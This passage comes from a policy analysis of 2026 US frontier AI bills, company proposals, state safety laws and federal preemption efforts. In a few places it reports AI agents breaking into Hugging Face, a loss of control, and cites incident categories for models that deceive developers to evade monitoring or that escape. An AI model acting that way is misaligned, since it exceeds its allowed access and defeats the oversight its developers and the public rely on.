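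The bill partly makes up for this by requiring a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days. The June draft only permitted such rules. Large developers would also have to send the government summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

Other changes weaken the bill. A failure of a model's safeguards no longer counts as an incident by itself. The June draft would probably have required Anthropic to report the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report only if something worse had followed, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control. But the bill adds one new kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

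The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising them makes sense as training becomes cheaper and ordinary models pass 10²⁶ operations. But better methods could let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power, and officials would then have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

### Can private verifiers do the job?

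Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. He likes it because Congress would license organizations to judge each company's framework instead of legislating technical standards that would soon be outdated. Fathom, which also supports the bill, expects the licensed organizations to compete and keep improving their methods.

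Competition could have the opposite effect if companies choose the most agreeable verifier. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license. The government must revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier assessed turn out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

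A licensed verifier would have less reason to fear lawsuits from the victims of a disaster. They could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations might do this work, because one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But almost complete immunity would make the public depend heavily on the government to notice a careless verifier in time.

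The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers at least a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. This fixes a problem in the June draft, which would have required audits that nobody might be able to perform. But a slow or unwilling administration could postpone the requirement indefinitely by not issuing a license.

### Suspending a dangerous model

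The largest addition to the June draft is the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop the model's development, its release or the developer's own use of it. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

An order would take effect when officials served it on the company. It would have to identify the model and the danger, set a timeline for compliance, and state what must change before the secretary lifts it. A final order would also need written findings of fact. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN.

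This would fix several faults of the letter Lutnick sent Anthropic in June, which gave no details of the security concern and left the company to negotiate the conditions for lifting the controls. An order under the FRONTIER Act could also protect the public from American criminals, which an export control isn't designed to do.

The requirements might also have prevented the June shutdown. Officials would have needed evidence of a present or impending risk that Fable 5 would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They would have had trouble showing this because Anthropic found that eight other models could reproduce Amazon's most serious result.

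The same threshold could keep the secretary from acting on smaller incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without causing anything close to the required harm, as far as is publicly known. OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours, but the secretary could have suspended the models only by showing that a catastrophe was imminent. Still, the suspension power covers models in development or internal use, and none of the testing bills would let the government stop those models because of a bad test result.

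Under the bill, the secretary alone would make the decision. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. A secretary could spare a favored company despite a warning, or act against a disfavored one on weak evidence. A judge or congressional committee could at least examine the written findings.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the terms it leaves undefined

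OpenAI published a plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), two days before the House draft. The plan proposes "reverse federalism", in which states work out common rules, Congress adopts them nationally, and the federal law displaces state laws on the same frontier risks. It cites the safety laws of California and New York and an Illinois bill as evidence that a consensus already exists. If OpenAI is right that these measures have common requirements, Houchin's warning about 50 different laws is overstated.

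Like Obernolte and Trahan, OpenAI wants published frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits and protection for whistleblowers. It also wants the most capable models to undergo mandatory evaluation by the Commerce Department's center before release, once the center has the staff and equipment. The center could recommend fixes but couldn't block a release. If the center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

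OpenAI says companies should report serious incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, that rule wouldn't have required a report about the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The House draft and the FRONTIER Act both cover internal incidents.

Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyzed the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan objects that OpenAI never defines "severe risk," even though the term determines what companies must test for, which whistleblowers are protected and who is liable for harm. A company could satisfy an undefined duty with almost any test. Khan compares the problem with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

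The House sponsors avoided some of this by using numbers, such as 50 casualties and $1 billion. But their definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control," which they don't define. A lawyer could argue that an agent that ignored one instruction but stopped when told to was never out of control. Officials would need to settle such cases in regulations before they could fine anyone with much confidence.

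Khan thinks the greatest danger is that Congress could end state laws before the federal replacement works, because there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of better AI). The danger is just as real in the House draft, which would preempt state laws immediately but delay audits for a year. A simple remedy would be to start preemption only when the first audits begin.

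OpenAI makes a security argument too, calling American leadership in computing power a safety strategy and asking for tighter export controls. But it also urges countries to develop shared ways of measuring recursive self-improvement. It worries that without them, competition could intensify and make it harder to tell when developers need more safeguards.

### Anthropic's move from June to October

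Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its own framework and an essay by Dario Amodei. Khan describes Anthropic's proposal as a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Anthropic was therefore asking for stronger federal power than OpenAI or the House draft had proposed. Two days later, Lutnick put export controls on Anthropic's models.

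By October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department couldn't stop a model on its own but could ask a federal court to stop it. To win, it would have to show an imminent and foreseeable danger that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do $1 billion in damage. The draft would also displace some state laws, including California's frontier safety law.

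Safety advocates objected that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the bill could make dangerous models harder to suspend. This is plausible, because the government had stopped two models in June without going to court, and a company could argue that a new law with a specific court procedure replaced such improvised methods.

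Anthropic had a reasonable case for involving a judge after what happened in June. A court would demand evidence and could protect a company from an official with a grudge. But going to court first might delay an urgent order by days. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by letting an order take effect immediately and be set aside later. The high threshold is harder to defend in a proposal from Anthropic, which had said in June that it should be possible to stop a model that failed a test.

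Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy work, replied that the company would change its preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds. Anthropic revised its position once the public could read the draft, so it had evidently expected a different audience.

### After the election

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, and that the pieces of the original package could be recombined for a December floor vote. No hearing appears to have taken place by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress acts first.

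Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte in the next Congress, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. They wrote on December 1 that he hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

It would also preempt only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one, so the federal law would set a national minimum instead of a uniform standard. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, a state that allowed 15 days would lose its rule, but a state that required reports within 24 hours could keep its rule.

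This change removes most of what the industry would have gained from the bargain. Developers would still have to track the strictest rule in every state, so Houchin's objection to a patchwork would apply to the new bill. Even with the new Democratic majorities, Trahan would need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and the president could still veto the bill.

### Did the China argument change the duties?

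Between June and July the duties became stronger for the largest companies and lighter for some middle-sized ones. The biggest addition is the secretary's power to suspend a model, and the biggest reduction is in the number of companies that would need a licensed verifier to judge their safety plans. Trahan's revision would add duties and, as far as the reports show, remove none.

Competition with China is a weak explanation for the gains. The sponsors introduced the suspension power three weeks after Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic, an episode Trahan had condemned for its lack of law, process and oversight. Orders with written findings and conditions for their removal appear to address that complaint directly. The Hugging Face intrusion can't explain much, because OpenAI admitted responsibility only two days before the bill came out. Fathom says the sponsors made substantive improvements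 in response to comments on the June draft.

The lighter treatment of middle-sized companies is consistent with a general argument about competition. When Obernolte announced the FRONTIER Act, he said that it focused on the largest developers and would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". But lawmakers often exempt smaller companies from expensive audits in industries where China is not a concern, so Obernolte might well have treated these companies more lightly even without a foreign rival.

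The China argument had a clearer effect on preemption. Houchin used it to defend preemption, and the June draft justified preemption on grounds of international competitiveness. Yet preemption shrank with each new version, from all laws on developing AI models, to laws on a few subjects, to laws weaker than the federal one. Democratic opposition explains the first reduction better than a change of mind about China does, and the election probably explains the second.

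Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports Obernolte's bill, told Saxena that competition with China was the argument he kept hearing against safety rules. He responded by planning a bill that would let American labs, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety tests. The June draft would instead have officials build coalitions on AI standards that exclude China unless the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with world trade rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Liccardo wants Congress to pass the safety rules while also reducing the pressure of the race, which would give opponents less reason to say the rules help China.

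## State safety laws and the federal effort to override them

While frontier AI bills stalled in Congress, three states enacted binding rules for developers. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, New York the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. The California and New York sponsors argued for their bills mainly on public safety grounds, so those two laws can be compared with federal measures that officials justified by security or competition.

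### The California bill that Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 but did not become law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a weapon, a cyberattack or a model acting on its own.

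Investors, AI companies and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Many feared that it would drive startups out of the state and discourage developers from publishing model weights. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should write the rules for frontier AI because the technology had such large implications for national security. Congress had no comparable bill close to passage, so in practice OpenAI was citing national security as a reason for having no binding rules for the time being.

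Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when a small specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a developer was using its model for something risky, and that it might hold back useful innovation. He did not cite China as a reason. He also didn't accept OpenAI's view that states should stay out, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress didn't act.

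His point about small models has merit, but it probably wasn't decisive. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 53 requires much less of developers, which seems to explain his change of mind better.

### What the three states enacted

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
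|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same as in California | Developers of models above a computing threshold |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new model | The same as in California | Safeguards for frontier models, with audits of compliance |
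| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Not compared here |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft | Framework must describe it | Framework must describe it | Not compared here |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Not compared here |
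| Date | Vetoed September 2024 | In force January 1, 2026 | In force January 1, 2027 | Signed July 2026 |

Under SB 53, a large developer chooses how to test for catastrophic risks and how to protect unreleased weights, then must follow the plans it has published. Suppose a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, then releases one untested. California's attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million, or about 0.17% of that revenue. If the developer had promised only to "consider" such tests, it might not have broken the law.

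The reporting duty has a large gap. In California, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but, as far as is publicly known, physically hurt no one, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

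New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the release ban and cut the fines by 90 percent, bringing the law close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

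Illinois went further on verification, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Mondaq. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law's safeguards. In September 2026 California passed two laws that could help supply such auditors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as creating state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

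### Safety arguments and industry consent

California's legislators warned in the findings at the start of SB 53 that AI could enable hacking and biological attacks, and that developers could lose control of it. The federal testing bills cover most of the same dangers, but the legislators presented them as threats to the public and never mentioned China. In New York, Hochul said that the federal government was failing to protect people and that her state would protect them.

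Competition still played a part. SB 53's findings open by describing California as the world leader in AI, and the law provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support research and startups. When Newsom signed it, he said the state could protect its communities while its AI industry continued to thrive. He was defending California's economy, not claiming the law would help the United States beat a rival, so he only had to show that it wouldn't drive companies away.

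Legislators in California and New York also have a legal reason to leave foreign rivals out of their bills. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against doing business with companies active in Burma because it interfered with federal sanctions. A state that announced it was regulating AI to contain China would invite a similar challenge. The absence of China from these laws therefore doesn't show that legislators tried the China argument and found it weak.

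The companies' consent may have mattered more than any justification for the laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes a journalist who says OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed, and who expects less industry resistance to a federal law modeled on it. The laws' requirements suit large developers fairly well because the leading ones were already publishing their own safety frameworks. DNA suppliers supported mandatory screening for a similar reason.

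### How the race argument was turned on the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate's budget procedure doesn't allow a filibuster, so the bill needed only a simple majority there. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, rewrote the moratorium to tie it to federal broadband money. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China, and Cruz told the Senate that China was among those who hated the moratorium.

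The argument that the moratorium would help beat China failed, largely because of objections about domestic harms. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz but then abandoned it, saying it didn't do enough to protect children and musicians. Her withdrawal broke the coalition behind the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

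Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, where Congress usually puts security measures. They dropped the idea in early December for lack of support, and Trump acted without Congress on December 11.

His Executive Order 14365, published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. To win, it continues, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It doesn't name China. The order directs federal officials to put pressure on states in several ways:

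- The Justice Department was to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would become ineligible for certain broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that displaces conflicting state laws.
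- The FTC would explain when federal law against deception overrides states that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

Trump singled out only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. But he also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That instruction could cover SB 53, which works mainly through disclosure.

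Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules. He said it should spare state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI, but he made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. A state therefore faces less federal opposition if it regulates what chatbots say to teenagers than if it regulates their help with biological weapons, although biological weapons are more closely tied to national security.

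The complaint about 50 regimes is fair for some businesses. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that preemption would bring the federal government $600 billion through 2035, though most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on December 1, 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave conflicting rules on age verification as an example of the problem. That conflict has little to do with frontier safety, and frontier developers face much less variation among state laws because New York's thresholds and main duties largely follow California's.

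### A year of federal challenges

*March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the order doesn't itself invalidate any state law. A president can't repeal a state statute, so the order's effect depends on courts, agencies and funding.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the litigation task force on January 9, 2026. Its best-known case is xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's discrimination law, which the Justice Department joined in April. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that an April 27 court order, agreed to by the parties, pauses enforcement but doesn't strike the law down. In May, before any judge had ruled on the original law, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Governor Jared Polis had worried about the law's effect on innovation since he signed it in 2024.

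In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The government doesn't appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December.

The FTC voted on July 1 to propose a policy statement arguing that federal law can override state laws like Colorado's. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed the version at issue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's theory applies poorly to the frontier laws because a developer can publish a safety framework without changing its model's outputs.

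The threat to withhold broadband money could cost states the most. Congress created a $42.45 billion program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet, and about $21 billion was left after states finished their construction plans. States hoped to spend some of it on "non-deployment" purposes such as job training and telehealth. Trump's order would deny these funds to states with onerous AI laws. New Hampshire alone has nearly $200 million at stake.

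Nearly ten months after the order, the Commerce Department still hadn't issued rules for spending the money. Senators from both parties asked for the rules in September, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). The department did approve the main construction plans of all 56 states and territories. It approved Illinois's plan last, on August 25, weeks after the state enacted SB 315, but officials attributed the delay to the plan's cost. States with frontier laws therefore seem to have lost nothing so far that can be traced to those laws.

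The delay also helps explain why no state appears to have challenged the order itself in court, since a state has a much clearer case once it has lost money. The government may well lose such a case. According to an analysis in Lawfare, courts require clear permission from Congress before an agency uses federal funds to change state policy, and a broadband law doesn't give permission to reshape AI rules. Opposition would come from Republicans as well as Democrats. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* lists several prominent Republicans among the governors and attorneys general who objected before Trump signed the order.

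States kept legislating despite the threat. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order, and Illinois legislated the following summer. Levy (2026) found that some states were increasingly passing AI regulations, and that legislators were returning with narrower bills after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the federal effort at the end of November 2026 still consisted of an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

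### Do public-safety arguments work better?

States passed binding AI laws without mentioning China, while Congress passed none. But the states differ from Congress in too many other ways for this comparison to show that supporters of AI rules should stop talking about China.

The most obvious difference is party control. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states. In Republican-controlled Utah, a similar bill failed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI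 Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and the bill died in the Senate.

The letter did more against a frontier safety law than the task force has, without a lawsuit. But Utah shows that the public-safety case can appeal to Republicans when their president isn't opposing it. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027. Florida, another Republican state, has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

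Bills also face fewer procedural hurdles in California, where the legislature can pass most of them by a simple majority and one senator can't block a bill by objecting to it. In the US Senate, supporters of a frontier bill normally need 60 votes. This difference probably didn't decide the outcome in California, though, because both of Wiener's bills passed the state Senate with well over 60% of its votes.

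Supporters of the security framing can add that states have no armies or spy agencies. A governor can require a safety report but can't order classified tests of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon. Members of Congress are responsible for defense, and colleagues will ask them about China whether or not they want to discuss it. Fiefia thinks that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep their authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety.

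In California, Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and defended both mainly on public-safety grounds, and both went to the same Democratic governor. SB 1047, which could have stopped a model's release, failed, while SB 53, which relied on disclosure, passed. New York's bill also lost its release ban. Public-safety arguments therefore didn't keep either state from weakening its rules, even though conditions in both were unusually favorable. A bill's demands on developers seem to have mattered more than its sponsors' arguments for it.

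None of the three states requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model, so their laws are weaker in this respect than Romney's 2024 bill or the American AI Security Act. A critic could fairly describe the California and New York laws as paperwork requirements with small fines.

But the paperwork is compulsory. A large developer can't opt out of SB 53, as it can with the White House's voluntary review, and a state attorney general can sue a company that ignores its own published framework. No similar official enforces the September accord. The state requirements will also remain in force under a new president unless Congress or a court overrides them. Even a small fine comes with an official finding that a company broke its safety promises, which investors, customers and federal lawmakers could use.

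The next legislative sessions should help distinguish between some of these explanations. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats took full control of six more states in November 2026. If those states pass frontier laws and Utah's Senate rejects Fiefia's bill again, party control will look like the main cause. A law in Utah would suggest that the public-safety argument can succeed with Republicans too.
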